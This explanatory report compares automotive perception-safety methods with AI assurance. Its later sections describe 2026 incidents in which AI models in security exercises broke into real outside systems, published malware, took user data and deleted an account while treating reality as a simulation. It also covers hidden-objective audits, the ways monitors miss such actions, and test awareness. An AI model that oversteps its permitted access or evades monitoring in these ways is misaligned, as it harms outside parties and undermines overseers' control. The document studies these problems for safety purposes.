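*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of this problem. It used 96 scenes from KITTI, a dataset of real street recordings, and Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates the same drives in a simulator from the same camera positions. Ten image generators each produced a synthetic version of every scene. The researchers gave the real and synthetic images to three fixed models, one for predicting the steering angle, one for marking the drivable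 area and one for marking the lane lines. This gave 2,880 comparisons (96 × 10 × 3).

To locate the evidence behind an output, the software searches for a small change to the image x that shifts the output by a set amount. If x* is the changed image, the map of decisive evidence is

M(x) = |x* − x|, averaged over the colour channels

The pixels that had to change most are the most decisive. The software shrinks the maps of the real and synthetic images to 16 × 16 cells and calculates the average squared difference between them. A large difference suggests that the model relied on different parts of the scene in the two images. A second measure groups the evidence by type of object, such as road, pole or sky, to show which types became more or less important. On average, poles, traffic lights, vegetation and terrain were less important in the synthetic images.

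The researchers ranked the 2,880 comparisons by the synthetic image's apparent fidelity and by how far the decisive evidence had shifted. Apparent fidelity combined the image's visual similarity to the simulator's picture with the agreement between the model's outputs on the real and synthetic images. In 426 comparisons (14.8%), the image ranked high on apparent fidelity even though the evidence had shifted considerably. Of these, 163 involved the steering model, 116 the drivable-area model and 147 the lane-line model.

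The rule that flagged 14.8% of simulated tests compares cases with each other, so it would flag some even if every shift were harmless. The 14.8% is therefore not an estimate of how many tests are misleading. If apparent fidelity and shifts in evidence were unrelated, the expected share would be 13.5%, or about 389 cases. The excess is statistically significant but amounts to only 37 cases. More importantly, a faithful appearance and a similar output were very weak indicators of whether the model had used the same evidence. Rank correlations between output agreement and the shift in evidence ranged from −0.14 to +0.22, and were close to zero on 60 further pairs from two other scenes.

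"Faithful" is also relative here. In Safaei and colleagues' lane-line example, output agreement was 0.20, which counts as high only because the average was 0.12. Their examples for steering and drivable area, at 0.94 and 0.83, are much better illustrations of a right answer that may have had a different basis.

#### The planted control

A shift in the map could be noise from the method, so the researchers also tested the method on a known shortcut. They trained two copies of the steering model. One learned to read the steering angle from the brightness of a small patch in the top left of the image. The other was trained on images with the same type of patch but random brightness, so it had to keep using the road.

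On 60 new frames, the researchers set the patch to match the original model's own prediction. Both copies then agreed with the original equally well, with a score of 0.66, so comparing outputs could not distinguish them, but comparing maps could. The copy that relied on the patch had 3.5 times as much decisive evidence in the patch as expected by chance, compared with 0.7 times for the copy that used the road. Its maps also differed from the original model's 2.1 times as much as the other copy's did.

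This is good evidence that the method can detect a reliance that does not show in a model's outputs, at least for steering and for a compact patch away from the road. A similar control did not work for the other two models. The researchers also have not yet shown that the method can detect a misleading cue in the synthetic images, which is the case that matters most for simulation. A preliminary attempt with a simpler way of planting the cue produced no significant response.

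#### Disagreement between explainers

Safaei and colleagues repeated the measurement with a different explanation method, based on plain gradients, and again found little connection between output agreement and shifts in evidence. The two methods gave similar rankings of cases by size of shift for the drivable-area model (rank correlation 0.87), but much less so for steering (0.13) and lane lines (0.11).

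The planted control worked only for the steering model, yet the two methods gave almost unrelated rankings for that model on ordinary images. A successful control with a bright patch in a corner therefore doesn't establish that a map is reliable on ordinary scenes. Safaei and colleagues recommend using the measure to screen large sets of images, not to score any one generator precisely.

They also tried to use the measure to improve the generators. One of the ten generators was a baseline, and the other nine had additional training objectives, some rewarding similar outputs and others similar evidence. None of the nine significantly reduced the shift in evidence compared with the baseline, and the three whose training focused on the steering model produced visibly poor images. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had reported an improvement, but it adjusted the generator more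 lightly and used a different test. With 96 pairs, the researchers could have missed a modest benefit, but for now a developer can't assume that training on this measure will make synthetic images more trustworthy.

#### A one-sided rule

Safaei and colleagues propose using a mismatch to block simulation evidence, send it for review or help explain a problem. They treat a match as removing only one source of doubt, not as certifying anything. This is sensible and follows the same logic as the two arguments above. A confirmed shift is a specific problem to investigate, but seeing no shift is reassuring only to the extent that the method would have revealed one.

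Screening takes little computing time. Each map takes about a second on one GPU, and the main set of comparisons took roughly 50 minutes. A developer who tests a detector on generated pedestrians without stripes could first check whether the detector relies on the same evidence in ordinary generated images as in matching real ones. If it doesn't, the stripe test's result may not apply to real streets, and the developer would need to record real examples.

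### A place in the safety case

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, divides the safety case for a trained component into six stages. Each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for it, and a discovered shortcut can affect all six.

| AMLAS stage | What the crosswalk shortcut would add |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Crossings without visible stripes, as part of the described environment |
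| Safety requirements | A minimum recall for pedestrians away from crosswalks |
| Data management | Enough of these pedestrians in the training and test data |
| Model learning | A comparison of how much candidate models rely on stripes |
| Model verification | Results on edited images and on fresh recordings |
| Model deployment | Tests of the whole car, and monitoring for missed pedestrians |

Most of these entries are ordinary requirements, datasets and tests. They are included because of the interpretability results, but an assessor can check each one without trusting a heat map.

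Markus Borg and colleagues published a complete example of such a safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). SMIRK is an open-source pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator, and the safety case applies AMLAS to its trained component. When the radar reports an object ahead, a YOLOv5 detector decides whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then rejects images that differ too much from the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for something the detector wasn't trained to classify. The operational design domain is deliberately very small.

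This design could fail to catch a shortcut. The safety cage can prevent unnecessary braking, but if the detector misses a pedestrian because a cue is absent, the cage has no detection to check. The scene may not look unusual either. A separate set of test images might also not expose the problem if it came from the same simulator.

A discovered shortcut would fit well into SMIRK's safety argument. Suppose an analyst found that SMIRK's detector relied on the plain background behind each pedestrian. The team could add a requirement for cluttered backgrounds, generate images with them, and test whether the car still brakes. If the operational design domain contained only plain backgrounds, the team could record the shortcut as harmless within that domain.

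A search that finds no shortcuts should have a less prominent place in the safety argument. An annex in ISO's August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 uses "assurance claim points", where the developer explains why an assumption, inference or piece of evidence in the argument deserves confidence. For example, the main argument might cite 99% recall on test images. At the claim point for that figure, the developer could report that it looked for cues that might inflate the result and found none, name the methods it used, and give their detection rates on planted shortcuts. The developer should disclose if it hasn't measured those rates.

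A defensible entry, with invented figures, might state that a team spent 400 hours searching, confirmed six shortcuts, fixed four and contained the other two with restrictions. It might add that the same tools found 60% of planted cues that were small objects, and that nobody had tested the tools on cues that affect the whole image. The developer would then not lower its estimate of residual risk because the final search found nothing, and would still drive the full test distance.

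## What carries over to general AI systems

Developers train a language model to continue text, and they make it an agent by letting it take actions, such as running commands on a computer. Like a learned detector, either can behave hazardously when nothing in it is broken, and nobody can list every input that would expose a weakness. But ISO wrote its process for a machine with one job, and people use general AI systems for almost anything. A group of incidents from 2026 shows that some parts of the process carry over to these systems better than others.

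### Four tests that reached real systems

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analysed the incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must retrieve hidden information from a fictional organisation's computer. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment, built by an outside partner, connected to the internet.

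| Model | How its written reasoning described the target | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a company's database |
| Internal research model | Part of a sealed replica of the internet | Entered an unrelated party's system, then stopped when it recognised a real company's name |
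| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company that belonged to the exercise | Downloaded user records and deleted an account |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Gained administrator access to an outside system and read one person's data |

Each run took 10 to 34 hours of active work. The models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic adds to its released models, which is normal for such tests.

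When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it considered them closer to operational failures. By September, it had concluded that the models were also misaligned, meaning that they behaved in ways their developers did not intend. It identified biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which a model pursues a task even when this could cause harm. In SOTIF's terms, the July account describes a fault in the test equipment, and the September account adds an insufficiency in the models.

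### A stated operating domain

A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it should work, such as motorways in daylight. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed defining such domains for AI in general. Khlaaf argued that without a defined domain, nobody can assess the risk of a general model, because it has too many possible applications. The remedy is to choose an application, describe the conditions in which the system should work, and assess the hazards within those conditions.

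Restricting a system to a specified domain works well for a narrow product. The developer of an assistant that answers questions about train times can specify its topics, languages and users, and have it reject everything else. A general assistant's domain would have to include medicine, law, programming and poetry. A description that broad excludes almost nothing, so it gives a tester little guidance.

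Driving is open-ended, as is the use of a general AI model. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can list every driving situation, yet developers still have to cover the essential ones. But a carmaker decides what the car is for, whereas users of a general model keep finding new uses for it after its release.

Limiting what an agent can reach is easier than limiting what people may ask of it. A developer can list the computers, accounts and files an agent may use, and block access to the rest. In the four incidents, none of the prompts listed the permitted systems, and the only limit they stated, a lack of internet access, was false. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. An agent's operating domain therefore needs a barrier that does not depend on the model correctly identifying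 its surroundings.

### A tolerable level of risk, fixed before testing

For automatic emergency braking, ISO could derive a tolerable rate of false alarms from statistics on rear-end collisions. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that SOTIF assumes losses come mainly from crashes. A general AI system could give bad medical advice, break into a computer or help someone make a weapon, and no single accident statistic covers all of these.

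It is also unclear what to count as exposure. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents spanning six runs, or one run in 23,500. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only the seven runs in the table, or one in 69 million. The two rates differ by a factor of about 3,000, although they describe nearly the same events. A risk assessment needs a different rate, which is how often a model behaves hazardously when it has an open connection and a task it cannot finish.

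Counting failures also requires a definition of failure. A labelled image has a correct answer, but there is no agreed correct output for a request for career advice or a summary of a political dispute. Developers can partly avoid this problem by judging the harm instead of the answer. Two people who disagree about the best way to solve a security exercise can still agree that deleting a stranger's account is unacceptable. Judging harm doesn't help much when the harm is slow or diffuse. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which could amplify bias or cause psychological harm. They point out that some definitions of catastrophic harm, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, exclude such effects.

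Even so, developers can set a criterion for a particular hazard in advance, and the history of Mythos 5 suggests why they should. Anthropic trained two versions of the model. Training for the first included some early "alignment environments", exercises that reward a model for respecting limits, for instance by accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic left them out for the second, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier runs, and its scores were comparable to a previous model's. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing the environments a mistake.

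Comparing a model with its predecessor lets standards slip gradually. If each of five releases is two percentage points worse than the last, each drop may look like noise, but the fifth release is ten points worse than the original model. An acceptance criterion prevents this because it stays the same across releases.

Some AI companies set thresholds in advance, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which Feakins and colleagues compare to the integrity levels in ISO 26262. But these thresholds mostly concern what a model can do and which safeguards that requires, so they don't set a tolerable failure rate.

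It may be impossible to put a number on the risk of the worst harms. Feakins and colleagues note that if a release had even a tiny chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity in a conventional risk calculation would appear to be infinite. They suggest the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means stopping only when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This lets a developer argue about whether the risk is low enough without a figure, though the answer depends heavily on who judges what is disproportionate.

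### From trigger to harm

The incidents fit the order of the SOTIF chain well. A test condition activated a weakness in the model, which led to hazardous actions and then to harm to outsiders. The weakness is harder to classify.

| Fact | Closest SOTIF term |
|---|---|
| The environment had an internet connection that the prompt denied | A fault in the test environment, and part of the triggering condition for the model |
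| The model could not complete its task | Part of the triggering condition |
| The prompt did not list the permitted systems | Insufficiency of specification |
| The model had no working way to give up | Insufficiency of specification, or a fault where an existing command failed |
| The model treated evidence of a real system as part of a simulation | Performance insufficiency, with reservations |
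| The model continued although the target might be real | No good equivalent |

The second condition is clearest in three of the incidents. The research model's target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, the early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable, and Opus 4.7 had already tried about 1,800 actions without success. For Mythos 5, Anthropic is unsure whether the model's route was the intended solution.

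The trigger does not require the misconfiguration. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model again took unauthorised actions. Fixing the connection in one partner's environment would therefore have contained the problem without removing the trigger.

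To find out which facts mattered, Anthropic replayed the transcripts from chosen points with edited evidence, much as a developer might erase crosswalk stripes from an image. Opus 4.7 acted against the real website in about 69% of unedited replays. Adding a registration record that showed a long-established business made almost no difference. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read and changed nothing. An explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero. For this model, a statement about permission mattered much more than evidence that the target was real.

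The research model originally had no command for ending a broken task without penalty. When Anthropic added one, the model gave up in every replay within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 had such a command, but a second misconfiguration stopped the command from working, and the model tried to give up seven more times.

Mythos 5 is harder to classify. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly reached that judgment for only 1% of its actions. "Performance insufficiency" is therefore an awkward label, since Mythos 5 could read the evidence correctly. One could still call this a performance limit that appears only in long runs, as with a detector that works on single images but not on whole approaches.

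That description doesn't cover what happened when the evidence became stronger. At one decision point, clearer signs that the target was a real system raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which the model went ahead stayed at about 45%. When a detector misses a pedestrian, the planning software doesn't get the information it needs to brake. Mythos 5 had the relevant information in its own reasoning, but that didn't change what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet stopped the model from following its original route.

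Recklessness might be a gap in the training specification, which may not have made stopping a good enough outcome. Some evidence supports this. When Anthropic continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with more alignment environments, the resulting model had an average biased-reasoning score of about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. But Anthropic found no single root cause, so a developer cannot yet use the SOTIF label to decide what to repair.

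The assumption that everything was simulated also resembles a learned shortcut. Anthropic trains its models in many simulated environments, and suggests that this may bias them towards concluding that they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. That rule would be right almost everywhere in training but wrong on the real internet. The evidence from training supports this hypothesis only weakly. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, Anthropic found reckless or dishonest acts that the model justified by calling the environment simulated.

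These replays need placebo edits, just as tests with edited images do. When ordinary replays started from the point where the research model had originally stopped, it backed off within ten turns in 5.5% of them. Inserting a statement that the environment was real raised this rate to 100%, but neutral text alone raised it to 14%.

### Forecasting rare failures

After 1,000 test queries without a failure, the zero-event bound still allows for many failures if users will send billions of queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to get more information from such a test.

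A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a query that usually gets a harmless answer can occasionally get a harmful one. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. They could often calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. It can be used like a measure of near misses, since a query with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is more worrying than one with a probability of 1 in a billion, even if neither has yet produced a harmful answer.

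The forecast depends on how these probabilities grow in the most dangerous queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, it roughly follows

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants. They estimate both from the ten highest probabilities in the test and then extend the curve to a larger n.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst query in 10,000 will have an exponent of about −2.7, or a probability of 0.2%. The worst in 100,000 will have an exponent of about −1.8, or a probability of 1.7%. A developer could therefore predict a noticeable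 risk before seeing any harmful answers.

Jones and colleagues first tested this on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, using up to 1,000 test queries and up to 90,000 simulated user queries. The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low can give false reassurance, and this happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a normal distribution.

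They also forecast whether a model would choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice questions under 100,000 standing instructions. Forecasts are most needed when no instruction in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. In those cases, forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method, a modest improvement.

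This part of the process may work better for language models than for cars, because a developer can run thousands of queries cheaply and measure how close each came to failure. But someone must first name the behaviour to look for, and the test queries must come from the same distribution as real ones. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the distributions differ, and their simulated deployments had at most a thousand times as many queries as their tests.

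Such a forecast would probably have missed the 2026 incidents. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its limits. Each of these features was familiar, but a curve fitted to Anthropic's tests could not have represented their combination.

### Right once and right every time

An average score can hide failures in language models as it does in detectors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions were grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants correctly on each of four tries, their average score fell to 85.8%.

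The strict measure also widened small gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try to 29.4 points behind. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model had got wrong, so these figures are not failure rates for everyday use.

The pattern of errors matters when looking for triggers. If GPT-6.2 Astra had had an independent 2.2% chance of error on every try, it would have got all 16 answers right for only about 70% of families. It did so for 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in certain questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model got wrong on all six recorded tries, and the other half came from questions it sometimes got right. The consistent failures behave like triggers, which engineers can reproduce and investigate, while the intermittent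 ones are closer to an error rate.

Even the repeatable failures are hard to describe. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries across all models. The other three variants together produced only 11 wrong answers in 324 tries. All four had the same logic, and reviewers had found nothing ambiguous in them. A useful description of the trigger would therefore have to be much narrower than "spatial puzzles of this kind" but broader than the exact question. Among the 12 best models, most of the families with any failure had failures on exactly one variant, so testing a few similar questions may not reveal the problem.

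### Searching for behaviour that a model hides

The hidden-objective audit by Marks and colleagues (2025) is a counterpart to the planted-shortcut tests in vision. They trained a language model to exploit known biases in its reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Teams that did not know the objective then had to find it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the teams used behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data.

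Three of the four teams succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the training data. This suggests outside auditors should get samples of the data, which a developer searching its own model already has. But four teams and one model are very little evidence. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made such tests repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. It used 56 versions of a language model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring one country's interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. All were further trained not to confess. The agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with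 ten guesses in its own words. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, and a second model that generates varied inputs for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Conversation, and an interpretability tool that steers the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

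The three best tools all used a second model to generate varied inputs, and none examined the target's internals. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier targets. On the versions trained more strongly against confession, the agent did slightly worse with interpretability tools than with conversation alone.

Sparse autoencoders did lead to one clear success. The agent identified a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with them and in 1 of 16 without them, because they revealed features related to governance and regulation. Two of the tools that used only the target's inputs and outputs reached 15 of 16 on the same target. In another case, the autoencoder produced features about the format of programming problems, which were directly relevant to the hidden behaviour, but the agent still failed to identify it. People who look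 at heat maps have the same difficulty getting from a clue to a correct description.

The average success rate was 22.2% for the hardest versions, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. If 30% of models had such a behaviour, an audit that found nothing would lower the probability that a given model has it only to about 25%, by the same Bayesian reasoning as for shortcut searches. The score also ignores wrong guesses, so it is a poor measure of how much work false leads would create.

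Results from planted behaviours depend on how researchers planted them. In an audit of similar models, *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that an agent without access to the internals did better on models that more readily stated their planted bias (rank correlation 0.79). A tool that performs well on such models may therefore do much worse on a real problem that the model never mentions.

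### Monitoring in use

Field monitoring carries over well, and in one respect is easier than for cars. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can keep a full record of the model's inputs, reasoning and actions, and search it again whenever someone thinks of a new problem. Anthropic's large search began with a simple scan for signs of internet access, and Claude then read the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. A developer that lets others download a model gives up this advantage.

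The search still depends on knowing what to look for and where. The incident with the early Opus 4.6 happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some.

An AI system's own account can hide a failure, as a car's log can. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. However, the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's incident if that model had not identified the harm and written about it. Monitoring transcripts both with and without the reasoning would therefore be safer than either alone.

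Waiting for reports from the field is also riskier when a single failure could be very serious. Anthropic has therefore added monitors that stop a test or training run when a model probes its boundaries or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Anthropic reports that these monitors reliably catch the behaviours seen in these incidents.

### When a model recognises a test

There is no reason to expect a car to drive differently just because it is on a test track, but a language model can detect signs that it is being tested. Anthropic warns that future models may behave better when they recognise a test. If they do, even a long record of clean tests would be weak evidence of how they behave in use.

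The 2026 incidents showed the opposite problem. Mythos 5 and the research model described the real internet as a simulation and took actions they might otherwise have avoided. Anthropic has since built simulated versions of the exercise and run each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The newer models took such actions only when they had correctly stated that the environment was simulated. The test therefore can't show whether they would do the same on a real system, so it is too early to conclude that the trigger has been eliminated.

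Developers can respond by adding and removing signs that a situation is real, as Anthropic did in its replays, and measuring how much the model's behaviour changes. A model that behaves acceptably only when it recognises a test, or only when it doesn't, has a weakness that developers can describe. A milder form of this problem exists in driving, where a detector may use different evidence in simulated images than in real ones.

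This response relies largely on what the model writes, and a model may not write down everything that influences it. Interpretability could help by comparing a model's statements with its internal state. Anthropic tried this with a tool that turns internal activations into plain-language descriptions. For 44 (19%) of 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning called the environment simulated, the descriptions suggested that it was real. A second tool found internal signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences calling the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text. The first tool's descriptions can contain made-up details, and Anthropic treats the results as weak evidence. It had more confidence in the model's written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions.

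These analyses came after the incidents. Anthropic had described milder forms of both problems in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, but its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Since 2024, researchers have proposed safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models. Google DeepMind and Anthropic refer to safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK AI Security Institute has published several outlines. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* discusses two types of argument about misalignment: inability arguments, that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried, and control arguments, that the safeguards around the model would prevent the harm.

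An inability argument was not available in these incidents because the models could break into real systems. A control argument might have worked with the usual safeguards in place, since Anthropic found that its classifiers for cyberattacks would have blocked the three incidents it tested. But the test ran without the classifiers because they would also have blocked the exercise itself. Uber had similarly switched off Volvo's emergency braking to avoid interference. In both cases, the people running the test removed one layer of protection and needed another that did not depend on the system under test.

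Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, argue that safety cases for frontier AI focus too much on release. In their view, these cases argue that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is considered safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the argument. A similar safety case for AI would record decisions such as the removal of the alignment environments from Mythos 5's training, with the reasons for it and the risk it might add. A reviewer who saw only the final test scores would have little reason to ask about that removal.

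Feakins and colleagues discuss an objection to safety cases by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that they have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a good safety case does collect evidence about risks throughout development, and that Greenblatt's criticism applies to documents written only to confirm a decision. That is a fair description of good practice, but a company that wants to release a model still has an obvious incentive to argue that the model is safe.

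Khlaaf's doubts concern particular methods, such as failure mode and effects analysis, that come from hardware, where parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Khlaaf argues that these methods don't suit AI, because its failures are systematic and follow from its design. This objection applies less to SOTIF, which deals with inadequate designs from the start. Khlaaf also warns against treating alignment as a substitute for safety. As in SOTIF, the distinction matters because a system can do exactly what its developers intended and still harm someone.

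Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to borrow more from safety engineering, but they expect many of its quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI. A carmaker can base its safety requirements on established standards and decades of accident statistics. Feakins and colleagues wrote in 2026 that frontier AI developers still had no comparable body of standards to draw on.
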